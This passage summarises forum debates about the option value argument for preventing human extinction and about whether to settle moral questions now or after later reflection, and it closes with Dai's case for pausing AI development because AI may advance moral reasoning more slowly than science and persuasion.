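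In a later forum discussion, one user proposed preserving options as a principled way to act for people who feel clueless about the long-term effects of their actions. Another replied that this doesn't avoid the problem, because one still has to judge that keeping options open will lead to a better future. The second user added that the option value argument for preventing extinction already had a bad reputation among researchers, even those who work on preventing extinction. If that is accurate, the post attributed to Oswald-Drummond mainly brought an existing criticism to a wider audience.

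Commenters also disagreed about this on *Reminder*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong about unsolved questions in ethics. One complained that people made the option value argument "in a very misleading way", and defended acting on firm moral convictions now. Another asked why anyone would settle such questions today, when people will later have much better tools for examining their own reasoning. The first replied that waiting has downsides, and that strong convictions had led to ideas that a more uncertain person would probably have missed. Both feared that people's reflection could go wrong even with obedient AI systems to help.

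Dai has argued that those better tools may not arrive in time, because AI training works best with huge amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. AI might therefore speed up science and persuasion much more than moral reasoning. He favours pausing AI development now, partly to work on this problem. A pause would also preserve options, but by giving people time to become wiser before they hand over control, which human survival alone does not guarantee.
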